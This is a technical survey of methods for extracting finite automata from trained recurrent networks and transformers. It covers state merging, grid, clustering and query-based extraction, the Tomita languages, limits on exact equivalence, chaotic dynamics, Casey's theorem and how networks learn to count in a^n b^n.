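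The shading was hard to learn when the middle part had the same probabilities after both first letters. After 900,000 strings, the network clearly predicted the right last letter in 75% of cases and the wrong one in 6.3%, and made no clear prediction in the rest. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues then changed the training strings so that one arc in the middle part had a probability of 0.8 after T, and a different arc had a probability of 0.8 after P. A network trained on these strings predicted the last letter correctly every time, even on test strings with equal probabilities. The first letter now affected predictions within the middle part, so training on those predictions helped the network preserve information about that letter rather than erase it.

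### Comparing hidden states with the minimal automaton

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, started from the automaton, so they didn't have to decide where to cut a cluster tree. They generated about 500 random regular languages, whose minimal automata had up to 14 states, and trained a recurrent network for each language to recognize whether a string belonged to it. They then ran the network and the minimal automaton on the same strings and trained a decoder (a kind of probe) to identify the automaton's state from the network's hidden state.

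Decoding accuracy is the share of steps at which the decoder identifies the right state. A second measure, transitional accuracy, also takes the transitions into account. Let f be the decoder, F the network's update rule and δ the automaton's transition table. Transitional accuracy is then the share of steps at which

f(F(h, x)) = δ(f(h), x)

Decoding a hidden state and then updating the automaton must give the same result as updating the network and then decoding. Topological conjugacy has the same requirement, but here the decoder can map many hidden states to one state of the automaton. The decoder can't reveal redundant states, because it gives them all the same label.

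Linear decoders did as well as nonlinear ones, but neither did very well, and accuracy fell as the automata grew. Michalenko and colleagues suspected that the networks were combining states of the automaton. They merged the two states whose merger raised accuracy most, and repeated this until two were left. Merging always makes decoding easier, because with a single state the decoder can't be wrong. But their mergers helped more than random ones, and a few were usually enough to reach 90% accuracy. They concluded that the networks represent an abstraction of the minimal automaton, in which "superstates" stand for small sets of the automaton's states.

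In a language of simple email addresses, for example, the first mergers joined two states that both read runs of letters from a to d in different parts of the address. In a language of dates, the method mostly joined states at the same position in the string.

This seems to conflict with the rule that a correct network never has fewer states than the grammar. A network that really merged two states of a minimal automaton would misclassify some strings, which is quite possible here because the networks only had to reach a certain accuracy and each had just 1,000 training strings. Michalenko and colleagues also made the strings outside the language by swapping or shuffling the characters of strings inside it. If every valid address has one @ sign, then so did every invalid address in training, and the network was never trained to reject addresses with two.

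Another possibility is that the networks do distinguish the states, but too faintly for the decoders to detect. Michalenko and colleagues also trained very large nonlinear decoders, and none reached zero error even on its own training data, so I think this is the less likely explanation. We could settle the question by testing whether the networks accept the ungrammatical strings that the merged automaton accepts.

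### How states merge during training

A network can get every training string right even if each string has its own hidden state, so it isn't obvious why equivalent states should ever merge. To find out, van Rossem and Saxe's *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units to report whether it had read an odd or even number of 1s. The training data contained all strings of up to ten digits. At every pass through the data, they extracted an automaton by treating two hidden states as one if they were closer than 1% of the states' standard deviation.

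The automaton began with a few states and grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every string. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite. At that point the network's error also dropped on much longer strings, with no sign of failure in tests of up to 10,000 digits. The final automaton still had many redundant states, but Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method for merging equivalent states, reduced it to two, Even and Odd.

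In all 103,460 pairs of states that merged, both states had the same future outputs. This task required that, because merging the states for an odd string and an even one would have made one of the two answers wrong. It is more surprising that the states merged at all. They didn't merge because the whole state space shrank, since the average distance between hidden states grew throughout training.

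Van Rossem and Saxe's explanation relies on continuity. Suppose two nearby hidden states require the same output, and the network already gets one of them right. Moving the other towards it will then usually improve the second prediction too. In their simplified model, the squared distance between the two states at the end of training is

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

B is zero only if the two strings require the same output after every continuation in the training data. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of continuations and with how strongly the outputs depend on the hidden state. If B is zero, d² equals A when A is positive and 0 when A is negative. So the hidden states merge only if the two strings' required outputs always agree and A is negative.

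Small initial weights make the network's states move closer together with each digit, so the states for long strings start out closer to one another than those for short strings. The model predicts that short strings will keep separate states, which accounts for much of the redundancy. It also predicts that states will merge only with enough training data and small enough initial weights. When van Rossem and Saxe varied both, they found a sharp boundary between networks that learned only the tree and were right about half the time on strings of 100 digits, and networks that were always right.

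An extended version of the model may also explain the tree. If two equivalent states change at different speeds during training, they can move apart before they merge. In the experiment, this happened most often for pairs of strings with very different lengths.

The paper goes too far in claiming that a finite learned automaton must match the task if the training data include all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task automaton, which is two here. An automaton that was correct for ten digits and then answered "even" forever would also fit all the training data. We know the extracted automaton is correct because it reduces to Even and Odd.

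Networks trained on random automata with up to seven states gave similar results. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction, the hidden states did not clearly merge, but the number of distinct attention patterns (the weights with which each position draws on the others) rose and then fell. The transformer evidence is weaker because the count depended heavily on the threshold distance below which two patterns counted as one. With a much larger or smaller threshold, the method found either one state or as many as possible throughout training.

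## How is a finite automaton extracted from a trained network?

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues and, later, Michalenko and colleagues already had an automaton for each language and only had to compare the hidden states with it. Someone who doesn't know what a network has learned has to build the automaton from the network itself. Most algorithms for doing so follow the same steps:

1. Run the network on many strings and save the hidden state after every symbol.
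2. Choose a partition, which divides state space into regions, and treat each region as one state.
3. Record which region each symbol leads to from each region.
4. Label each region with the network's output there.
5. Merge equivalent states.
6. Test the automaton on strings that played no part in the extraction.

### A toy network with one unit

Here is an invented network with a single hidden unit. It reads 0s and 1s, starts at h = 0, and follows the rule

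hₜ = (hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)/2

The result is always between 0 and 1, so we can leave out the squashing function. The network outputs "yes" if h is at least 0.75.

| String | Hidden state | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0.5 | no |
| 10 | 0.25 | no |
| 11 | 0.75 | yes |
| 110 | 0.375 | no |
| 111 | 0.875 | yes |

The simplest partition has one region for each answer, "low" for values below 0.75 and "high" for the rest, but it is too coarse. An input of 1 takes the network from 0 to 0.5, which is still low, but from 0.5 to 0.75, which is high. The low region therefore has two different next states for the same input, which a finite automaton can't have.

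Four equal intervals remove the contradiction. Each interval below includes its lower end but not its upper end.

| Region | Answer | Next region on 0 | Next region on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0 to 0.25 | no | A | C |
| B: 0.25 to 0.5 | no | A | C |
| C: 0.5 to 0.75 | no | B | D |
| D: 0.75 to 1 | yes | B | D |

A and B have the same answer and lead to the same next regions, so they are equivalent. Merging them leaves three states, and the resulting automaton accepts exactly the strings that end in 11.

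For this network we can prove that the automaton is right for every string, because for a given input the update rule sends every point in a region to the same next region. Every value from 0.5 up to 0.75, for example, goes to B on a 0 and to D on a 1. With a real network, analysts normally have only a sample of the points in each region, so they have to rely on the last step, the test.

This test can measure fidelity or accuracy. Fidelity is the share of strings on which the automaton gives the same answer as the network. Accuracy is the share on which it gives the right answer for the language the network was meant to learn. If the network makes mistakes, a faithful automaton must make the same ones.

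### An equal-interval grid

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, which gives qᴺ cells for N units. Their algorithm starts from the network's initial state and tries every input symbol. Each time it reaches a new cell, it adds a state to the automaton and tries every symbol from there too. If the cell was already visited, it only records the transition. The search stops when no new cells remain to explore, and a standard algorithm then merges equivalent states. In their worked example with two units and three intervals, the search visits six of the nine cells.

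The algorithm takes a cell's transitions only from the first hidden state to reach it. It therefore doesn't detect when other states in the cell have contradictory transitions, and the automaton can be wrong. In the toy network, two intervals put 0.5 and 0.75 in the same cell. The search reaches 0.5 first, labels the cell "no", and produces an automaton that rejects every string. With three intervals, the automaton has three states, the correct number, and agrees with the network on all 15 strings of up to three digits. But 0.375, the state after 110, is now in the same cell as 0.5, the state after 1, so the automaton wrongly accepts 1101.

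Omlin and Giles choose q by trying 2, then 3, and so on, and keeping the first automaton that classifies all the training strings correctly. With the toy network and a training set of strings of up to three digits, they would have stopped at q = 3, one step too early.

They tested the rule on networks with eight hidden units, trained on a random language whose minimal automaton has ten states. For the 25 networks trained on 1,000 strings, the average error rates were as follows:

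| Test strings | Networks | Smallest consistent automata | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 digits | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 100 digits | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 1,000 digits | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

The smallest automata classified the longer strings much more accurately than the networks they came from, which means they disagreed with those networks on at least 4.5% of these strings. They therefore matched the grammar more closely than they matched the networks. Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' errors to internal states that become less stable as strings get longer. The automaton can't drift in this way, because the search replaces every hidden state with the first one found in its cell.

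They conclude that the smallest consistent automaton always did best, which slightly overstates their results. With only 50 training strings, the others did about as well, and all were wrong on roughly 40% of the test strings.

The main weakness of the grid is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of units. Eight units with two intervals each give 256 cells, but 50 units give about 10¹⁵. The search only visits the cells that the network reaches, but there can still be too many. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, ran the grid method with q = 2 on networks with 50 to 500 units per layer. It hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds, and the incomplete automata often had more than 60,000 states, although the languages had minimal automata of about ten states. Almost every string of 1,000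 letters reached a missing transition. On the strings that didn't, the automata often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time, but this may only show that nearly every hidden state had its own cell.

### Clustering and the Tomita languages

Clustering puts the regions where the hidden states are, so it avoids covering all of state space with cells. The usual method is k-means, which places k centres among the saved states, assigns each state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats the last two steps. The computation needed to measure a distance grows only in proportion to the number of units. But the analyst has to choose k, and the method relies on nearby states behaving alike.

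Researchers usually compare extraction methods on seven small languages that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. The state counts below leave out the "dead" state, from which no further input can lead to acceptance.

| Tomita language | Strings that belong to it | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 1 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 2 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s anywhere before an odd run of 0s | 4 |
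| 4 | no 000 | 3 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is divisible by 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any run may be missing | 4 |

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, used k-means with 20 clusters to group the states of networks that had learned these languages perfectly. They assigned each cluster the most common answer and next cluster among its states. The resulting automata were correct for the first six languages. For the seventh, the method produced an automaton with a single state, which scored 57%, not much better than guessing.

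A majority vote hides contradictions much as the grid's first-visit rule does. Neither method can detect and split a region that is too large. On harder languages, Weiss and colleagues tried up to 100 clusters with little success. For a network trained on simple email addresses, the clustering method returned an automaton that rejected every string.

### Learning by queries

Weiss and colleagues use L* instead of fixing the partition in advance. L*, an algorithm published by Dana Angluin in 1987, learns an automaton from two kinds of query. In a membership query, it asks whether a string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the reply must include a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in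 every case. With both kinds of query, L* finds the minimal automaton in time polynomial in its number of states.

L* keeps a table of answers, with a row for each prefix and a column for each continuation. For the toy network, it starts with the empty continuation only. The empty string, 0 and 1 all get the answer "no", so L* proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything. Suppose the reply is the counterexample 11. L* then adds the continuation 1 and, after a few more membership queries, has this table:

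| Prefix | Answer after the prefix | Answer after the prefix and a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty), 0, 10, 110 | no | no |
| 1 | no | yes |
| 11, 111 | yes | yes |

The three different rows become the three states of the automaton. Two prefixes share a row if they get the same answers for every continuation tried so far. L* therefore uses the Myhill-Nerode definition of equivalence, but with a finite list of continuations that grows with each counterexample. None of the steps so far uses the network's hidden states.

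The network can answer membership queries directly, by classifying the string. It can't answer equivalence queries, so Weiss and colleagues approximate them using a partition of the network's state space. They start with a single region and run the network and the proposed automaton on the same strings, shortest first. Any string that the two classify differently is a counterexample.

In the other case, two different states of the automaton correspond to the same region. In the toy network, suppose that the partition has the regions low and high, and that L* has proposed the correct three-state automaton. The network is in the low region after both the empty string and 1, but the automaton is in two different states. The continuation 1 distinguishes those states, so the algorithm runs the network on 1 and on 11. The network outputs "no" for 1 and "yes" for 11, as the automaton predicts. The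 partition is therefore too coarse, and the algorithm splits the low region to separate 0 from 0.5. If the network had given the same output for both strings, the automaton would have been wrong about one of them, and the algorithm would have passed that string to L* as a counterexample.

A support vector machine, a classifier that leaves as wide a margin as possible between two groups, makes each split. Every split after the first adds only one region, however many hidden units there are. The first divides the space along up to ten units and can create about a thousand regions. Without this larger first split, the algorithm tended to stop too early and accept a tiny, wrong automaton.

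L* proposes only minimal automata, so every state in the result reflects a difference in how the network classifies some pair of strings. The automaton can have too few states, but it can't have more than the network's language requires. With the grid, a badly placed boundary can add unnecessary states that remain even after minimisation.

Weiss and colleagues trained one network on each of the seven Tomita languages. Each network had two layers of 100 gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Their method extracted the correct automaton for every language in less than two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on random languages defined by automata with five or ten states, and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. The method finished with the correct automaton in 36 cases. In one other case, it stopped at a two-state automaton for a five-state language.

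Using the partition also revealed counterexamples that random testing missed. Two networks learned the language of strings made up of letters and balanced parentheses, which no finite automaton can recognise at every depth of nesting. L* proposed automata that were correct to increasing depths, and each new counterexample was usually one level deeper. For the GRU network, the final automaton handled eight levels and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings. When Weiss and colleagues searched for counterexamples with random strings instead, the final automaton handled two levels and agreed on 87.12%, because random strings are rarely balanced, let alone deeply nested.

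### When the right automaton is the wrong answer

Weiss and colleagues also trained an LSTM to recognize strings that contain 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s in that order, with letters scattered among them. It classified all 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. L* produced the correct automaton for this language after 9.5 seconds, but after another 85 seconds the search found that the network accepted "aca11", which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5. The correct automaton for the language therefore did not describe the network exactly. After 400 seconds, the latest automaton had 118 states and classified more than 99.9% of the sampled strings the same way as the network.

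The network trained on email addresses had also scored 100% on its training and test strings, yet it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method found this mistake in under two seconds but never found a good automaton for the network. One automaton it proposed had 134 states and did hardly better than chance on the training set. L* treats every answer from the network as exact, so when the network makes irregular mistakes, L* keeps adding states to account for them. A long extraction with many states may therefore mean the network has learned something other than the intended language.

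### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis need no equivalence queries. They run the network on a small set of strings and build a tree with one state for every prefix. Each state carries the network's answer and its hidden state after that prefix. At first the tree can only classify the strings that went into it. The algorithm then merges two states if they have the same answer and their hidden states h₁ and h₂ point in nearly the same direction:

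cos(h₁, h₂) > 1 − κ

Merging creates loops, which let the automaton handle strings of any length. Finally, the algorithm merges any equivalent states that remain. Van Rossem and Saxe extracted the automata for their odd-even network similarly, but with a distance threshold instead of an angle.

This method assumes that hidden states that should be merged are almost identical, which is reasonable if the network is saturated. In a saturated network with the squashing function tanh, every unit is at −1 or 1, so every hidden state is a corner of a cube with d dimensions. Two corners that differ in a single unit have a cosine of 1 − 2/d. For real hidden states, scaled to unit length and at most a distance ε from their corners, Merrill and Tsilivis prove that the algorithm merges only states that belong to the same corner if

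√κ < √2 (1/√d − ε)

With 100 units and full saturation, κ must be below 0.02. The chosen value, 0.01, satisfies the condition as long as ε is below about 0.03. The safe threshold shrinks as the number of units grows. The time for each comparison is proportional to the number of units, and the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of prefixes.

On Tomita 2, a threshold of 0.5 merged too many states and left an automaton that accepted only the empty string. A threshold of 0.01 left many redundant states, but minimisation reduced them to the correct two. Setting the threshold too low is therefore safer than setting it too high, because minimisation can remove redundant states but can't separate wrongly merged ones.

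With 300 short strings per language, the method recovered the correct automaton for Tomita 1 to 6 in every run. For Tomita 7, it averaged 99.62% accuracy and recovered the correct automaton in three of five runs. Accuracy here equals fidelity to the network, because the networks made no mistakes.

Extraction also became easier when training continued after the networks had stopped making mistakes. For Tomita 6, extraction from the same network required far fewer strings after 20 training passes than after two. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that the extra training brings equivalent hidden states closer together, which fits what van Rossem and Saxe later observed.

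### Training the partition into the network

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2018) changed a trained recurrent network so that it has only finitely many states. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the recurrent network's hidden states. Each unit in the autoencoder's compressed layer can only be −1, 0 or 1. They then inserted the autoencoder into the recurrent loop, so that every hidden state passes through it before the next step. They did the same for the inputs, and trained the combined network further to recover any lost performance.

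With B units in the compressed layer, there are at most 3ᴮ states, however many hidden units the original network has. The analyst chooses B, but reducing the number of states this way requires additional training. The method assumes the network can still do its task after compression. Koul and colleagues applied it to networks that play Atari games, and found a perfect policy for Pong with three memory states and ten kinds of observation. However, this automaton describes the altered network, and the original may have stored more information.

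### Why exact equivalence is out of reach

None of these methods proves that the automaton and the network agree on every string. Weiss and colleagues point out that even a perfect match between their partition and the L* automaton doesn't prove this.

On a real computer, each hidden unit has a fixed number of bits, so the network is a finite automaton. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) gives the number of states as 2ᵏᴰ for D units with k bits each. For 100 units with 32 bits each, this is 2³²⁰⁰, which has 964 digits. Rabin and Scott's test would show whether the network matches a five-state automaton, but it would require running both on every string shorter than 5 × 2³²⁰⁰ symbols.

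If hidden units can hold numbers of unlimited precision, no algorithm can decide in every case whether two recurrent networks are equivalent. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves this using a network that simulates a computer program. A single unit can store a whole list of binary digits w₁, w₂ and so on as the number Σ wᵢ/4ⁱ, and two such lists are enough for a network to simulate any program. The first network in the proof simulates a program and gives two possible next symbols a probability of 1/2 each until the program halts, when the probabilities change. The second network always gives each symbol a probability of 1/2. The two are equivalent only if the program never halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

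*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) extends the result to a network and a probabilistic automaton, which assigns probabilities to strings. The problem is undecidable even when the automaton has only one state.

We could settle for checking that the network and the automaton agree on all strings of up to m symbols, which an algorithm can always do. But Marzouk shows that this problem is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that can be solved in exponential time. The proof uses a one-letter alphabet, so there are only m + 1 strings to check, but the problem is still hard because m can be enormous even when it has few digits. With two letters, the number of strings grows exponentially with m, and there are already more than two million strings of up to 20 symbols.

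These results rule out a general method that is both exact and fast. They concern the worst case, though, and a particular trained network may be much easier to check, as the toy network was.

Random sampling can give a weaker guarantee. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, answer the i-th equivalence query by testing

n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

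random examples. If the automaton and the network disagree on more than a fraction ε of all examples, the chance that n tests all miss the disagreement is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). With the formula above, this equals δ/2ⁱ, so the total over all the queries is at most δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query needs 369 examples and the tenth needs 993.

The guarantee depends only on how the examples are drawn, not on the number of hidden units. But an automaton that misclassifies every deeply nested string can still pass if such strings make up less than 1% of the examples. A search guided by the partition is more likely to find these strings, but it doesn't give a probability of error.

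### Extraction from transformers

A transformer has no hidden state that it updates from one symbol to the next, so these methods need a substitute. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, used BERT, a transformer that reads the whole string at once and classifies it from the final vector of a special marker. They trained a recurrent network to reproduce this vector and the transformer's answers, then used Weiss and colleagues' method to extract an automaton from the recurrent network.

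| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Automaton's fidelity to the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1, 2, 4 and 7 | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 97.3% |
| Tomita 5 | 53.1% | 75.7% |
| Tomita 6 | 50.2% | 76.0% |
| Parity (odd or even number of 1s) | 50.1% | 99.6% |

The result for Parity is strange. The automaton's fidelity was 99.6%, but the recurrent network agreed with the transformer on only 49.9% of the strings, so the high fidelity can't come from the recurrent network imitating the transformer well. About half the test strings belonged to the language, so a transformer that gave almost every string the same answer would be right about half the time, and a one-state automaton would match it almost perfectly. If that is what happened, we learn very little about Parity from the high fidelity.

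For some languages that the transformer hadn't fully learned, the automata had around 30 states. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer memorised particular strings. This is not strong evidence, since the extra states could also come from the recurrent network used between the transformer and the automaton.

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) extract an automaton from a transformer without using a recurrent network. They treat the transformer's last vector before its output as the state. The transformer computes this vector from the whole prefix, so to find the next state they add a symbol to the prefix and run the transformer again. They also extend L* to Moore machines, which are automata whose states can have any number of different outputs instead of just "yes" and "no". This lets them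 study transformers trained to predict, for example, which symbols may come next.

Small, one-layer transformers were trained on seven languages, with three runs each, to report the target automaton's state after every symbol. The training strings had 32 digits and the test strings had 100. The extraction method recovered the exact target automaton in 19 of the 21 runs, usually in a fraction of a second.

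Two of the 19 were for Parity, which the transformers hadn't learned. On average they made their first mistake after about 17 digits, and near the end of the test strings they were right only 46% of the time. The search for counterexamples starts with short strings, where the transformers made few mistakes, so it stopped at the correct automaton for Parity before it found any of those mistakes. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method finds the right automaton whenever a transformer has learned the language, but finding the right automaton doesn't show that the transformer has learned it.

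The opposite combination occurred when they trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language. For the language of strings with only 1s, the target machine has a dead state that it enters after any 0. The training strings never lead there, and the transformers didn't learn it. Their accuracy near the end of the test strings was 0%. The extracted machine, which was the target without its dead state, matched the transformers 100% of the time. A reader given only this fidelity figure could not tell that the transformers had learned the wrong language.

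Adriaensen and Maene also criticise sequence accuracy, a common score for transformers that predict which symbols may come next. This score counts a string as accepted only if the transformer predicts that every symbol is allowed and that the string may end where it does. Once the transformer rules out one symbol, its later predictions for that string don't affect the score. A transformer can therefore get a perfect score without a dead state, whereas an extracted machine would show that the state is missing.

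### Larger alphabets and nested strings

Most of these tests use an alphabet of two or three symbols, and the search has to try every symbol from every state. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extract automata from networks whose inputs are vectors of real numbers, which amount to an infinite alphabet. They use lattice automata, which can recognise languages over such alphabets. Their algorithm is passive, meaning it learns from a given set of examples instead of choosing its own queries. They compared it with an existing extraction method on the Tomita languages, but these have only two symbols, so the comparison couldn't test the algorithm's main advantage.

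da Silva and Yovine extract grammars for strings with matching brackets. They build on an earlier method for recurrent networks, which searched the hidden states for counterexamples. Because they use random sampling instead, their version needs only the network's yes-or-no answers and also works for transformers.

da Silva and Yovine also found a flaw in the earlier method. When L* queried a string with unmatched brackets, the method rejected it without running the network, since no grammar of the intended kind could accept such a string. It therefore couldn't detect when a network accepted one. They instead pass these strings to the network. For one transformer trained on balanced brackets, the extracted automaton grew from 2 states to as many as 53, because the transformer accepted some unbalanced strings. The grammars for balanced strings still agreed on every tested example, for this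 transformer and for the 17 other targets. An analyst using the earlier method would have seen only the two-state automaton and mistaken the method's assumption for something the transformer had learned.

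## What happens when a network's states do not fall into finitely many groups?

Every extraction method returns a finite automaton, even if the network doesn't behave like one. For balanced parentheses, L* kept finding counterexamples nested one level deeper. *Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) describes a more troubling case, in which the extracted automaton seems to move at random although the network is deterministic.

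### Sensitivity to initial conditions

Kolen's network has three hidden units and receives no input, so its hidden state at one step determines all later states and outputs. It outputs A if the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen started the network from each of 1,000 hidden states inside a ball of radius 0.01 and ran it for 50 steps.

| Step | Outputs | Position of the 1,000 states |
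|---|---|---|
| 0 | all A | a small ball |
| 1 | all B | a ball stretched in one direction |
| 7 | A and B | on both sides of the output boundary for the first time |
| 10 | all A | no longer a ball |
| 17 | A and B | beginning to spread along a sheet |
| 50 | A and B | all over the attractor |

The largest distance between any two of the 1,000 states grew exponentially until the states covered the attractor, which is the set of states that the network's trajectories settle into. When nearby states separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region, the network is sensitive to initial conditions, a defining feature of chaos. The states in the ball aren't equivalent, because their outputs differ at step 7. An analyst who compared the outputs only at steps 1 and 10 would have missed this difference.

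A finer partition doesn't help, as we can see from a simpler system that Kolen also uses. Its state is a number x from 0 up to 1, and each step doubles x and drops the whole-number part. Suppose it outputs A if x is below 0.5 and B otherwise. If we treat these two halves as states, 0.1 goes to 0.2, in the same half, while 0.3 goes to 0.6, in the other. Half the points in each state stay and half leave, so the transitions look like coin tosses. With 1,000 equal intervals, each step stretches every interval over two intervals, so every state still has two possible next states.

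No finite partition can work here, because no two states are equivalent. The outputs are the binary digits of x, with A for 0 and B for 1, and any two different numbers differ in some digit. A region with more than one point therefore cannot be treated as a single state, and an exact automaton would need a separate state for every number.

An analyst who finds such split transitions might suspect that the partition is too coarse, or that the network has a source of randomness. Kolen thinks that telling a random system with few states from a deterministic one with many is probably intractable in general. His example shows that extraction can fail, but not how often, because he doesn't report training his three-unit network on any language. He also grants that none of this matters to an engineer who only wants a useful automaton and will discard the network.

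### Casey's theorem

Hidden states can also drift apart and still be equivalent, provided the output never changes. In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, Casey (1996) proved what properties a network must have if it behaves reliably as a finite automaton in the presence of noise.

The textbook chapter *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* states the theorem as follows. If a recurrent network robustly performs the computation of a finite automaton, its state space must contain a closed region for each state of the automaton. These regions don't overlap, and each has a non-empty interior, meaning that it contains at least a small ball of points. If the network starts anywhere in a region, it gives the same outputs as the automaton started in the corresponding state. The chapter also defines what it takes for the transitions to match. If the symbol σ leads from state qⱼ to state qᵢ, then

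f_σ(Xⱼ) ⊆ Xᵢ

where Xⱼ and Xᵢ are the regions for the two states and f_σ is the network's update for σ. The whole of one region has to land inside another, so the split transitions in Kolen's examples can't occur.

In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Horne and colleagues explain that the noise in Casey's setting may represent a computer's rounding errors. If noise can shift a state by up to ε, the network has to treat all states within ε of that state alike. Each region must then contain a ball of radius ε, and only finitely many such balls fit into a bounded state space without overlapping. A single unit with values between 0 and 1 has room for about 50 regions when ε is 0.01.

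A corollary of the theorem is that noisy recurrent networks of finite size can perform only finite-state computations. Casey found a mistake in his proof of this corollary and published a new proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998). Maass and Orponen show in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that the same limit applies to a broader class of systems, even when the noise is arbitrarily small.

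A network can match a finite automaton exactly and still not be robust. The toy network with the rule hₜ = (hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)/2 outputs "yes" if h is at least 0.75, and the string 11 takes it to exactly 0.75. The slightest downward error makes it reject the string. Suppose that we change the rule to

hₜ = (hₜ₋₁ + 2xₜ)/3

and the threshold to 5/6. Strings ending in 11 now lead to 8/9 or more, and all other strings to 7/9 or less, which leaves a margin of 1/18 on either side of the threshold. Each step cuts earlier errors to a third, so errors of up to ε per step add up to less than 1.5ε. The answers are therefore safe as long as ε is below 1/27, or about 0.037. Both networks recognise the same language, but Casey's theorem applies only to the second.

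For networks like the second one, Casey showed that a sufficiently fine grid will recover the automaton. He also showed that if a symbol leads from a state of the automaton back to the same state, the network must have an attracting set of hidden states. In experiments by Tiňo and colleagues, this attracting set was a fixed point. They also studied networks whose regions work for short strings but gradually degrade as the same symbol repeats. An analyst can still extract the correct automaton from such a network.

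The theorem assumes that the network is robust, so it doesn't refute Kolen. It doesn't apply to chaotic networks whose outputs depend on tiny differences between states, networks with no safety margin, or networks that would need infinitely many states to do their task. Before relying on the theorem, an analyst has to show that the network is not one of these.

### Counting without a counter

The language aⁿbⁿ consists of the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. No finite automaton recognizes it, just as none recognizes Rabin and Scott's strings with equally many 0s on either side of a 1. In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) trained 20 recurrent networks with two hidden units to predict the next letter in such aⁿbⁿ strings, with n up to 11. Both units' activations went up and down, although Wiles and Elman had expected one to rise with every a.

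For example, suppose a single number d measures how far the state is from a fixed point and on which side. It starts at 1, each a multiplies it by −1/2, and each b multiplies it by −2.

| String | d after each a | d after each b |
|---|---|---|
| ab | −0.5 | 1 |
| aabb | −0.5, 0.25 | −0.5, 1 |
| aaabbb | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | 0.25, −0.5, 1 |

The last b always brings d back to 1, and d never exceeds 0.25 after any earlier b. The network can therefore predict the start of a new string whenever d is above 0.5 after a b. The value of d is −0.5 after both aab and aaabb, which is correct because each needs one more b. But d is also −0.5 after a single a, so the network needs a second coordinate to record whether the b's have begun.

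In a trained network, the letters a and b have different fixed points. In one that Wiles and colleagues describe, each a moves the state towards a's fixed point at (0.44, 0.03), with an eigenvalue of −0.775. The first b moves the state close to b's fixed point at (0.05, 0.41), and later b's push it away again, with an eigenvalue of −1.36. The product of the eigenvalues is 1.05, so the expansion nearly cancels the contraction.

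A report from the University of California, San Diego, *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), gives two conditions for this to work. The product of the eigenvalues should be close to 1. In addition, the fixed point for a should lie on the line along which b's attract the state to their own fixed point. The first b can then carry the state across without losing the count. The report compares four networks:

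| Network | Eigenvalue for a | Eigenvalue for b | Product | Largest n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 | 8 |
| 2 | −0.7095 | −1.455 | 1.03 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 | 7 |
| 4 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 | 25 |

Four networks is a small sample, but *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses* (Bodén and Blair, 2003) checked both conditions on 60 networks of a different design. Bodén and Blair credit the conditions to *A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman, 1999). In the 60 networks, the eigenvalues averaged −0.68 for a and −1.42 for b, with a mean product of 0.96, and the second condition held almost exactly.

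Networks 1 and 3 have positive eigenvalues, so their states move steadily in one direction instead of alternating between two sides. The toy example suggests why such networks generalise poorly. With −1/2 and −2, the threshold can be anywhere between 0.25 and 1, but with 1/2 and 2 it has to be above 0.5, since d would be 0.5 after the second-to-last b. On a logarithmic scale, alternation therefore doubles the error the network can tolerate.

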